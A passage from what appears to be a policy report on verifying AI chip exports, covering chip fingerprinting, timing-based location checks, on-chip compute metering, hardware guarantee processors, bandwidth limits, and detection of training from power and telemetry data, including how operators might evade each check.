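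*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures how long each processing unit on a chip takes to reach different parts of the memory. On one chip under full load for six hours, the pattern hardly changed over 358 readings. The paper reports 100% accuracy in telling chips apart, but that result comes from only two chips of different models, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. An export official needs to distinguish thousands of chips of the same model, and for that the paper relies on earlier research.

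The method is more convincing as a check on the type of chip. An H200 and the newer B200 both showed two halves with a delay between them, while an older V100 showed no such delay. A tenant could use this difference to check, without NVIDIA's help, whether a provider has substituted an older chip for the one on the invoice.

Fingerprints are worse for privacy than keys because an owner can replace a weekly pseudonym but not the chip's silicon. Both pairs of researchers fingerprinted chips with ordinary software on rented machines, so a verifier allowed to run its own test code could use the same technique to recognise a chip that signs anonymously. An anonymous scheme therefore has to fix in advance what the verifier may run on the chip.

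## Verifying a chip's location and revealing only a region

A genuine signature from one of the 2,400 chips in Malaysia does not show where the chip was when it signed. The chip's own report of its position can't be trusted, because it would depend on equipment the operator controls. The main alternative is to measure how long the chip takes to reply.

### Timing the reply

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark server, starts a clock when it sends the chip a fresh random number and stops it when the signed reply arrives. The signal has covered the distance twice, so

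d ≤ v × t / 2

where d is the distance between server and chip, t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum.

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 ms after sending a request. If the signals went through fibre, the chip is at most 400 km away. If the operator used a faster link, such as radio, the chip could be up to 600 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the round trip would take at least 17 ms even at the speed of light in a vacuum, and the 4 ms reply rules out Shenzhen whatever equipment the operator has.

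The 600 km disc also includes Singapore and part of Sumatra, so timing doesn't show that the chip is in Malaysia. The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is so close to Singapore that the delays differ by only a few millionths of a second. An official who relies on timing has to replace the claim "no chip left Malaysia" with "no chip is in China".

For that claim, the official can base the time limit on the distance to the nearest Chinese territory. Leaving aside the small islands China holds in the South China Sea, that is Hainan, nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A round trip takes at least 13 ms at the speed of light, so any faster reply passes. An honest chip can pass with up to 1,300 km of fibre between it and the server, and Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km away.

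The clock also runs while the chip computes its signature, and each millisecond of computing adds 150 km to the strict bound. Distance bounding avoids this. Before the clock starts, the chip picks a secret random number and sends the server a commitment to it. The server then sends its own random number, and the chip combines the two in a very quick operation and returns the result. The chip signs both numbers only after the clock has stopped. A decoy computer in Malaysia can't answer in time on behalf of a chip in China, because it doesn't have the secret number.

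### Why a slow reply proves nothing

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because internet routes can be indirect. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes data sent from Moscow to New York, 7,500 km apart, that travelled 11,050 km by way of Munich and Helsinki. The report also notes that an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul. Under the strict bound, a reply that takes more than about 133 ms could have come from anywhere on Earth.

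Detours and congestion only lengthen the delay, so the server can send 50 challenges and keep the fastest reply. One reply under the limit is enough, even if the other 49 are slow.

Some honest chips will still never be able to prove their location. After experimenting with real network delays, IAPS thought the strict bound might fail to confirm chips that really are close to a server in more than half of cases. For the order in Malaysia, that could leave 1,200 honest chips without proof. Chips in one data centre share its internet connection, so they would probably tend to pass or fail together, and a closer server could fix the problem for all of them.

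How close the server has to be to the chip depends on how far the chip is from the border. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, which leaves a limit of 0.67 ms, so the server would have to be in or near Gdańsk. IAPS expects that several servers would probably be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia, each server might cover only one large city or subregion.

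The official should record a slow reply as "no proof yet", which is a reason to try again or ask the operator about its network.

### Cheating the clock

Assuming that signals travel slower than 300 km per millisecond gives a smaller region but makes the check easier to cheat. Some systems assume a speed even lower than fibre's 200 km per millisecond, based on how fast data usually travel between known places. A cheater can beat such a system with dark fibre, private cable that avoids the internet's queues and detours. IAPS estimates that leasing a strand between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Dark fibre can't beat the 200 km bound, though a radio link might, and nothing can beat the 300 km bound. A verifier who suspects a government of cheating should use the 300 km bound and pay for the extra servers it requires.

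Adding delay is much easier, and it can mislead a system that estimates a chip's position by combining the timings from several servers. Gill and colleagues (2010), whose experiment IAPS describes, moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Adding delay doesn't defeat a fixed limit on response time, such as 13 ms, because a chip in China that answers more slowly still fails the check.

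A cheater could also attack the servers. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which controlling a third of the servers shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. A test that uses one server fails completely if someone takes over that server, so the official might want a second one run by someone else. Neither should be in a country whose government the official suspects.

None of this helps if someone has extracted the chip's key, the weakness that led Tee and Happel to propose fingerprints.

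### What the server learns, and how to tell it less

Checking whether a chip is in China requires only a yes-or-no answer. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that timing could confirm a location "without sending any additional data". The message itself needs no additional data, but the server still receives a network address, and the reply shows that the chip was on. A serial number would also allow the server to link a chip's replies into a history. IAPS suggests using this kind of history to detect chips that have moved, by looking for changes in their usual delay.

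Most of this information is not needed to answer the official's question. The server can compare the delay with the 13 ms limit, record "yes" or "no proof yet", and delete the delay. A "yes" means only that the chip was within about 1,950 km of Singapore, an area that covers much of South-East Asia. A server in Kuala Lumpur that kept a delay of 1 ms from a nearby chip would have placed the chip within 150 km of the city.

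Adding servers also shrinks the region. IAPS puts the accuracy of delay-based methods at about 10 to 1,000 km, and reports that recent algorithms have brought the median error below 10 km where servers are plentiful. It sees advantages in the finest possible resolution, partly because a regulator could then look for large clusters of chips, but acknowledges possible privacy drawbacks. Finding clusters is a different task from confirming that a chip is outside China. An official permitted to confirm only that a chip is outside China should use the most distant server that can still confirm this.

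The operator can also hide its network address. Several data centres in Kuala Lumpur could send their replies through a shared relay, so that the server receives only the relay's address. The relay would add a small delay, which counts towards the 13 ms. The official has no security reason to object, because extra delay cannot make a distant chip look close.

Hourly checks would produce 8,760 entries per chip in a year, while monthly checks would produce 12 but could give a smuggler a month's head start. The official could choose the day without warning and give the operator six hours to obtain one fast reply from each chip. Six hours is too little time to fly a server back from China and install it, but enough for the operator to fit the check around its work, and the entry doesn't show when the chips were busy. Checking only a random sample of chips would reduce the records further.

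### Other ways to find a chip

| Method | What it can show | How someone could cheat | What the owner gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed reply | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | Copy the key or take over the server | A region, a network address and the fact that the chip is on |
| Satellite positioning | The chip's position, often to within metres | Broadcast false satellite signals | The exact building |
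| Network address lookup | Where the address appears to be | Route the traffic through another country | The address and usually the internet provider |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in the building | Display replicas | The layout, the equipment and perhaps the names of staff |
| Video inspection | Which chips the camera shows | Stage the scene or generate false video | Much the same, possibly with a recording |
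| Return request | The owner can deliver a particular chip at short notice | Put its serial number on another chip | The chip itself for some days |
| Check between neighbouring machines | A group of machines is still together | Move the whole group | Almost nothing outside the building |

Satellite positioning is far more precise than the official needs and much easier to fake. IAPS cites an attack on GPS that cost researchers about $200. The chip would also need an antenna, and AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that the signals often can't penetrate data centre walls.

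Network addresses are also weak evidence. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that the security firm Lava found 32 of NVIDIA's B300 chips at addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava warned that this was not definitive, because the traffic could have passed through China while the chips were elsewhere.

An inspector can learn much more than a landmark server, including information the inspection doesn't require. In another IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate on-site inspections as "invasive" and timed replies as "not invasive". They expect both to be highly effective, but inspectors can be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that smugglers linked to the server maker Super Micro had filled a site with non-working replicas with the right labels. One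 defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the equipment works. They also suggest asking a powered-on chip for a signed reply, which they consider stronger confirmation than its serial number.

Video is cheaper than a visit, and they rate it as moderately effective. The main worry is computer-generated footage of a data centre that doesn't exist or no longer has the chips. An auditor can make faking harder by giving staff unexpected instructions, such as to open a certain rack or hold up a code. Following each instruction may also show the auditor something the operator would rather keep private.

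Avellar and Grunewald are more enthusiastic about random return requests. An official names a chip, and its owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy or similar office. They argue that this would add little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its AI chips a year. But the owner has to hand the hardware to a foreign government, and may reasonably wonder what was done to it before it was returned. A Chinese operator under a treaty would probably refuse to reinstall it.

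Neighbouring machines can check that they are still close together by timing signals over the cables between them. An extra 100 metres of cable adds about a millionth of a second to a round trip, so the delay would reveal a machine moved to another building. This check fails if all the machines are moved together. Combining it with timed replies to a landmark server would let one machine answer for a whole rack, so the server would receive far fewer identifiers. The official would then have to trust the software that checks the rest of the rack.

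Timed replies only work once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so they can't detect a smuggler diverting a shipment on its way to Malaysia. I-Connect007, a trade publication, reports that sources in the supply chain knew of trackers in Dell and Super Micro shipments, commonly hidden in the packaging. Such trackers cover the journey, but they may also follow a lawful buyer who never agreed to it. Timed replies also don't work for data centres deliberately cut off from the internet, which would need inspections instead.

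### What it would cost

The summary of a 2024 IAPS report estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald cite the same report for a much higher estimate, in which the firmware costs under $1 million and the servers cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher estimate is safer for budgeting, but it still doesn't include the staff needed to follow up failed checks.

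Even so, the servers would cost only $2.50 to $12.50 per chip a year if the expense were spread over a million chips. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that about 70 random inspections a month would also cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. If inspectors visited larger sites more often, they would have a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months.

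On these figures, inspecting a million chips costs no more than timing them. But the cost of the servers should rise much more slowly than the cost of inspections as the number of chips grows, and the servers could detect a missing chip within a day if the official wanted daily checks.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, favours timing more firmly. Its report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* Only timed replies and physical inspections met all four criteria. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them. Feldgoise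 added that timing has serious limitations, and CSET recommends supplementing it with a small number of inspections.

CSET's verdict on security also counts against sending chips in for inspection, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective. They acknowledge that a cheater could put the requested serial number on another chip. Their higher rating seems fair if the embassy switches the chip on and requests a signed reply, because a false label would then no longer be enough.

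### Whether it works at scale

Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have made a basic version work on NVIDIA's H100. This suggests that existing chips have the necessary hardware, and AI Frontiers argues that NVIDIA would need only a firmware update to let them communicate with the servers. NVIDIA has since confirmed that it is developing a similar check using delays to its own servers, and the Fleet Intelligence software it now requires some customers to use records network delay, power use and temperature, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026).

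A prototype provides little evidence of how often correctly located chips would fail the check over months of use, which matters more than whether the method can work at all. If 1% of a million such chips failed a monthly check, officials would have 10,000 unexplained failures every month. They could not investigate each chip, but they could probably contact the much smaller number of data centres involved, because a poor connection would cause many chips to fail at once. A single rack that failed while its neighbours passed would be more suspicious.

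Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities, and tracking them would require vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. These problems are a weaker objection to a monthly check that requires a fast reply from each chip. Servers in friendly countries could run that check without China's cooperation.

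Supporters mostly accept that a determined cheater could defeat a software check. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says such a check would be less robust than tamper-proof hardware, but calls it a "powerful, low-cost deterrent", particularly for larger data centres. AI Frontiers likewise describes it as a useful early warning that could direct investigators to the right place. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. With smuggling on that scale, a check that catches only careless smugglers could still be worth a few dollars per chip. It would be much less useful to a treaty partner worried about one secret, well-funded cluster.

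The other objection from Tech Policy Press is that a chip still in Singapore may be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This objection is harder to answer, and it resembles Ansari's point about barred customers who rent computing power.

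## Metering computation and cluster size on the chip

A chip that never leaves Malaysia can still be one of thousands training a model large enough to be regulated. To detect this, a verifier needs a count of the chips' operations, or at least evidence of how many chips work together. The verifier does not need to read any code for this, but the device may have to read code to count reliably.

### The arithmetic

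The number of operations in a training run is

C = N × P × U × t

where N is the number of chips, P is the peak rate of each chip in operations a second, t is the time in seconds, and U is the utilisation, the share of the peak rate that the chips actually achieve.

Suppose 16,384 H100s train a model for 90 days. Each has a peak rate of 989 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a utilisation of 40% is realistic for a run of this size. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, which gives

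16,384 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5 × 10²⁵

The run passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 18 days and ends at five times that figure.

An invoice already shows N, P and t, so a meter adds only U. Without U, the verifier has to assume full utilisation, which gives a ceiling of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is above the 10²⁶ threshold in the revoked US order, although the actual run is well below it. Under a rule like that, a developer could use a meter reading, but not an invoice, to show that its run was below the threshold.

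However, anyone with both the exact total and the invoice could divide the total by the ceiling to get the utilisation, which shows how efficiently the developer runs its chips. Competitors would like to know this, so the developer would be better off if the meter reported only that the total was below the limit.

### Counters already on the chip

According to Ansari, the H100's performance counters track instructions, memory accesses and power, as well as operations and data traffic. One proposal he cites would add logic that compares a counter with a maximum set by a licence.

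The chip could sign these readings as it signs an attestation report. O'Gara and colleagues would ideally have the chip collect the readings in a protected area, since a signature does not prevent tampering with the meter. The counters also stop working in NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, so a verifier cannot use them to count tenants' operations while that mode protects the tenants.

Even an accurate counter records only a chip's total computation. Over the 90 days, each chip's counter would rise by about 3 × 10²¹ operations, whether the chips trained one model or forty.

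### The sealed guarantee processor

The most detailed proposal for a stronger meter is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a concept from David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure containing an AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor. If someone breaks into the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys, so the unit can no longer sign anything. The design would be open source so that rival governments could check it for hidden functions.

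*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts a component called the interlock on the only path for data and instructions into the chip. (The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) already included an interlock for instructions.) The interlock could let the guarantee processor read the developer's code, training data and model weights as they enter. The processor could also compare several sources, such as memory contents, network traffic and power use, so a cheater would have to falsify all of them consistently.

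The amount of data passing through the interlock depends on where engineers put it. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips over NVIDIA's NVLink connection, and 128 with the rest of the computer. An interlock next to the memory could monitor the most traffic, but would also have the most difficulty keeping up with it. Petrie and Aarne see the network card as a promising compromise, partly because data centres can replace it without redesigning the AI chip. The card can also read the chip's memory directly, although it doesn't carry the NVLink traffic between chips.

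The interlock still needs a count, which Petrie and Aarne assume it can take from the performance counters, work out from the instructions or estimate from power use. If it relies on the counters, much of their weakness remains, though the enclosure makes them harder to reach. A guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations to check that the chip reports them accurately. To check one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip, it would need roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

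For a simple count of operations, the guarantee processor can discard almost everything it reads. It keeps a temporary identifier and an operation count for each chip that contributed to the result, about 30 megabytes in total for a million chips. It would also keep hashes of data that entered from outside. A rule about training methods might require a record of every calculation and transfer, which would grow by about a gigabyte a second for a job on 100,000 chips. That record would also describe the developer's methods in far more detail, so a thief would have much more to gain from stealing it.

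The guarantee processor then reduces its records to "receipts". In an example from Petrie and colleagues, one receipt shows that devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations to a result. A second gives only the sum, and a third, the one the verifier needs, shows only that the sum was below L.

The developer would also control when a receipt leaves the device. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) promised that the device would send nothing out until its owner had reviewed and approved it. Dalrymple's original idea went further. The chip would apply the rules by itself, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. By 2025 the group had concluded that this was probably not feasible, because early versions would need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors need a register of owners and locations. A developer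 could therefore keep its count private but still have to tell the authorities where all its chips are.

### Attributing operations to one model

Adding up the chips' totals is difficult because chips constantly send one another results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip adds the incoming total to its own, A arrives at 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000, because its first 2,000 operations are counted twice.

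Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each chip. B's list reads "A: 2,000, B: 1,000", and B sends the whole list with its data. When the list reaches A, A compares it with its own and keeps the higher figure for each entry, so the total stays at 3,000.

Before a job starts, the operator restarts each chip to clear its memory. The interlock gives the chip a new temporary identifier and sets its count to zero. From then on, the list includes every operation that could have contributed to the result. If a chip runs a weather simulation and then joins a training run without restarting, the simulation counts towards the model. The method errs on the side of overcounting, so an operator close to a limit would have to restart its chips between jobs.

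The full list reveals how many chips took part and how they shared the work. Other guarantee processors need the list to avoid double counting when they combine results later, but the verifier doesn't. The list could be encrypted so that the verifier can read only the short claim.

These lists would also reveal one common way of splitting a run. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate runs of 10²² each. If the developer recombined the pieces on metered chips, their lists would add up to the full figure.

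A developer could get round this by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back labelled as training data, which would restart its count from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock hash all outside data and accept it only under certain conditions. An auditor might inspect samples to confirm that people, rather than a model, produced them, or the developer might have to show that the hash was already several months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations a run and a delay of three months, reaching 10²⁷ in stages would take more than two years. The delay is much better for privacy than an audit because nobody has to look at the data, but it would inconvenience an honest developer with fresh data. Small amounts, such as users' questions to a chatbot, could enter without explanation as long as the interlock kept a running total.

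A developer could train several models, each below the limit, and combine them afterwards into one system in which each handles part of the work. The models exchange little data, so Petrie and colleagues see no straightforward way for the chips to detect that they belong together. They think splitting a system this way would limit its abilities somewhat, and suggest that regulators could ask for basic details of all training runs and look for many similar runs happening at the same time. The regulator would then know much of the developer's project schedule, and a private meter was supposed to make that disclosure unnecessary.

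### Training, inference and number formats

Thresholds such as the EU's count only training, not inference (running a finished model to answer questions). In the example with 16,384 chips, a developer who falsely declared 85% of the work as inference would report only about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations of training, which is below the threshold.

Large training runs usually look different from inference. O'Gara and colleagues mention that training uses the chips steadily at close to their maximum and has particular patterns of communication. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against a developer that disguises its work, for example by adding pointless calculations. The list method partly avoids the need to classify workloads, because it follows the operations that led to a particular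 set of weights.

The line between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model may produce thousands of attempts at a problem and then learn from the better ones. Producing the attempts looks like inference but is done for training. Petrie and Aarne's method would count the operations used to produce attempts that reach the training chips, but they acknowledge that it might miss the operations used for failed attempts that are never sent there. Regulators would have to decide whether to count those operations before anyone could build a meter for them.

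A more mundane problem is that the number of operations depends on the number format. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, twice its rate for 16-bit numbers. If the developer in the example could do all its training with 8-bit integers at the same utilisation, the total would be 10²⁶ instead of 5 × 10²⁵, with the same chips and the same 90 days. An 8-bit operation is less precise, so the larger total doesn't imply a model twice as good. A meter that only counts clock cycles would record the same count for both runs.

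The EU's unit is the floating-point operation, so a meter that followed it literally would leave out integer arithmetic. The chip should count operations in each number format separately and combine the counts using a published formula. It can do this internally, so the verifier does not need to learn which formats the developer used.

### Showing how many chips work together

Evidence of a cluster's size can sometimes replace a count of its operations. A pod of 128 H100s, like the isolated groups that Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors check, would take two and a half years at full speed to reach 10²⁵ operations with 16-bit numbers, or 15 months with 8-bit numbers. If the operator can prove that the pod has no fast connection to other chips, a regulator has little reason to meter it. Petrie and colleagues likewise suggest that small, isolated clusters could be exempt from more detailed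 checks.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to enforce a limit on cluster size. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer or installer authorises the chips in a pod in advance, and the hardware restricts their links outside the pod. Under an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the cryptographic identity of other chips before communicating with them, and a regulator can raise or lower the number it may connect to.

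Petrie and Aarne explain how encryption could do the same job:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips on its list.
3. It creates a temporary key for its outgoing data, encrypts that key separately for each approved recipient and sends it to them.
4. The chips exchange data in encrypted form. A chip outside the declared group can't decrypt what it receives.

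The privacy of this scheme depends mostly on where the public keys come from. An outside authority that hands them out can approve or refuse each cluster, but it also learns the layout of every cluster before work begins. If each guarantee processor has its own table of keys instead, nobody outside needs to know the layout, and the processors could sign a statement that the cluster has no more than N chips. The local table is the better choice for a rule that only limits cluster size.

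Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take computing power equivalent to about 3% of the chip's. Dedicated circuits could handle the encryption with little delay.

A bandwidth limit is simpler, because the equipment only has to restrict how much data leaves a pod. Ansari discusses a proposed limit of 1 gigabyte a second. For a model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each, a complete exchange of updates is 200 gigabytes, which takes about 0.2 seconds at NVLink speed and 200 seconds at the limit. Training across pods would be impractical if they had to exchange updates every few seconds. The limit would barely affect inference, because sending text to 10,000 users at 100 bytes a second each would use a thousandth of it.

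But newer training methods exchange updates much less often. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, which was trained on scattered machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. On that schedule, a 200-second exchange would take up 9% of the time. The limit would have to fall to about 0.09 gigabytes a second before the exchange filled the whole interval, and a developer could respond by synchronising even less often. If such methods can produce models that match the best ones, which is still unclear, bandwidth limits will lose much of their value.

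Cheaters could also attack the limit directly. Although every chip enforces the limit for itself, O'Gara and colleagues point out that cheaters might need to compromise only a few devices to defeat it. Those devices could carry averaged updates between pods that were supposed to be separate.

Recent experiments support the basic idea. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports tests on AI chips in which bandwidth limits distinguished training from inference. It also cites a 2026 prototype from Amodo that uses data processing units, which handle network traffic, to limit the bandwidth of a tray of chips. These units sit outside the AI chip, so using them doesn't require waiting for a new chip design, but an inspector would have to check that no cable bypassed them.

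Another option is to tap the network and record the traffic. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps on the much heavier internal traffic would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% and would probably have to rely on random samples. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to get evidence of compute use from the traffic in and out of a cluster, but does not address undeclared chips. A tap gives the verifier more evidence than a bandwidth limit does, but someone has to protect the recorded traffic.

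### How close these meters are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. He based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Currently deployable | They omit privately owned chips |
| Recognising AI training from usage patterns | Currently deployable with cooperative operators; near-term otherwise | Tests against deliberate disguise |
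| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | A working prototype |
| Claims checked by a guarantee processor | Requires R&D | Strong physical security, which could take several years |
| Cluster limits enforced by outside equipment | Near-term | Bandwidth figures that stop large training runs but allow other work |
| Bandwidth limits built into the chip | Speculative | Chips designed with such limits |

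Amodo's prototype fits the "near-term" rating for outside equipment. It doesn't improve the outlook for limits inside the chip.

Guarantee processors have progressed less. In 2024, Petrie and his co-authors described work on a proof of concept made from ordinary parts and costing less than $5,000 a unit, but they did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements. Neither is a sealed processor that checks all the traffic of a leading AI chip, so Ansari's rating still seems right.

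Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the hardware into all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Developers of the largest models would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop using older chips. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a manufacturer that started at the end of 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2034. Ansari cites development and deployment times that add up to 5.5 to 8 years. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks possible, if at all, only for equipment that operators can add to existing machines.

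Ansari worries that this may be too slow. Governments can demand such changes while only a few companies make advanced chips, and he thinks more companies could be making them before the meters are ready.

Several questions that O'Gara and colleagues listed after their workshop are still open. They asked which measurements identify AI work without slowing it down, how to protect those measurements from deliberate manipulation, and how a regulator could change a cap remotely without creating a vulnerability for attackers to exploit. They also asked how an operator could replace a broken chip in a fixed set. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate of the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, a cluster of 16,384 chips would need about 74 replacements a year. Each replacement requires a secure procedure for admitting a new chip to the set, and a cheater would try to use that procedure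 to add extra chips.

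## What power, telemetry and network traces reveal

A government that distrusts its rival's chips has little use for a counter inside them, and a sealed guarantee processor is still years away. It could instead attach its own meter to the data centre's power cable, because the chips need electricity to run even if the operator rewrites their software.

Although a power meter reads no code or data, security researchers have used power readings to work out which model a chip was running and, in one experiment, to infer the age of the person whose text the model had processed.

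### Detecting training from outside the chip

During training, chips draw a lot of power while they compute and about 30% less while they exchange results. In a large run, thousands of chips go through this cycle together, roughly once a second. Inference has no such shared cycle, because servers keep adding new requests and dropping finished ones.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a building's power supply could detect this pulse. They simulated the power readings because companies keep real ones private. In half of the simulated data centres, one large training run used most of the power, and in the other half inference did. All of them also ran a few small training jobs in the background.

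The pulse speeds up and slows down, for example when a chip overheats and the others have to wait for it. Kimpson and his co-authors therefore used a sonar method that tracks a drifting tone. With false alarms limited to 1% of five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them. A simpler test for a steady tone detected 98% when the pulse did not drift, but only 23% under moderate drift.

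A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at every site. To avoid this, the verifier can keep a running score. For each window it finds p, the share of training-free windows that look at least as suspicious, and multiplies the score by

1 / (2√p)

A window among the most suspicious 1% multiplies the score by 5, one at the 25% mark leaves it unchanged, and the least suspicious window halves it. The alarm sounds when the score passes 1,000, so five windows in a row at the 1% mark are enough to trigger it. In the simulations, this rule raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 site-days and caught at least 87% of the runs that the operator was trying to hide within a day. The most successful way of hiding required 93% more computation in a small training experiment.

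The method detects a regular pulse, which other work can also produce, so a large batch of inference or a repetitive scientific calculation might trigger it. The researchers also built their own model for the inference half of the simulation and have not compared it with real data centres, so the 96% is a prediction of how the method would perform on real meters.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took real measurements, but on a single H200. They clamped a current probe around its power cables and made five-second recordings at ten million readings a second. The 930 recordings cover 17 open models of 4 to 21 billion weights, each doing inference and three kinds of training, as well as 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting. A classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even on models it had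 not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a short, quieter phase in which the chip updates the model's weights.

Gargiulo and Kulp disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise against a version of the classifier that had not been trained on it. The classifier detected the training at least 99% of the time under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, it detected the training 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and an additional rule raised that to at least 98%.

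The current probe needs a clamp on every chip it monitors and probably inspectors on site. Telemetry, the readings that a chip already reports about itself, is much cheaper. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine such readings, taken once a second, including power, temperature, clock speeds, how busy the chip is and how much memory it uses. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip, about 117 chip-hours in total, the paper's classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It was more than 99% accurate on types of chip that were absent from its training data.

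The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training work as training. At that rate, one check of 10,000 chips that were all running inference would produce 306 false alarms. A regulator could demand stronger evidence before acting, but it would then miss more real training. The detection rate also fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised workloads.

Rahman and Tajdari's method suits a cloud provider that wants to check on its tenants, because the provider controls the machine that collects the readings. It doesn't help a verifier who distrusts the operator, since the operator's software could report false readings. For that case, the researchers call for protected counters, signed readings and a check on the monitoring software, but these again require the verifier to trust the chip.

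All three studies tested for roughly the same thing, whether a machine was training a model. None measured how much undeclared work took place, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone cannot rule out such work.

### Checking work against a declaration

A verifier can also check whether a chip is running the work its operator declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the verifier records the current that the declared work draws, and a monitor later flags anything that looks different. The monitor needs no examples of training.

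Kimpson tested a monitor that uses current measurements on one H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. He recorded the current for 23.4 hours over 62 runs, at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared activities were processing prompts, generating answers and idling. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. It also detected all 188 training episodes hidden within inference on the test day, usually within about three seconds.

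It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only 29 minutes of that time. There were no false alarms during those 29 minutes, but that is too short a period to rule out a rate of six an hour.

An alarm from this monitor indicates an undeclared workload, which need not be AI training. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI calculations, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, where inspectors start by asking for an explanation. The monitor therefore requires tenants to disclose more than a training detector would. For example, a tenant running a private medical simulation would have to declare it or explain it afterwards.

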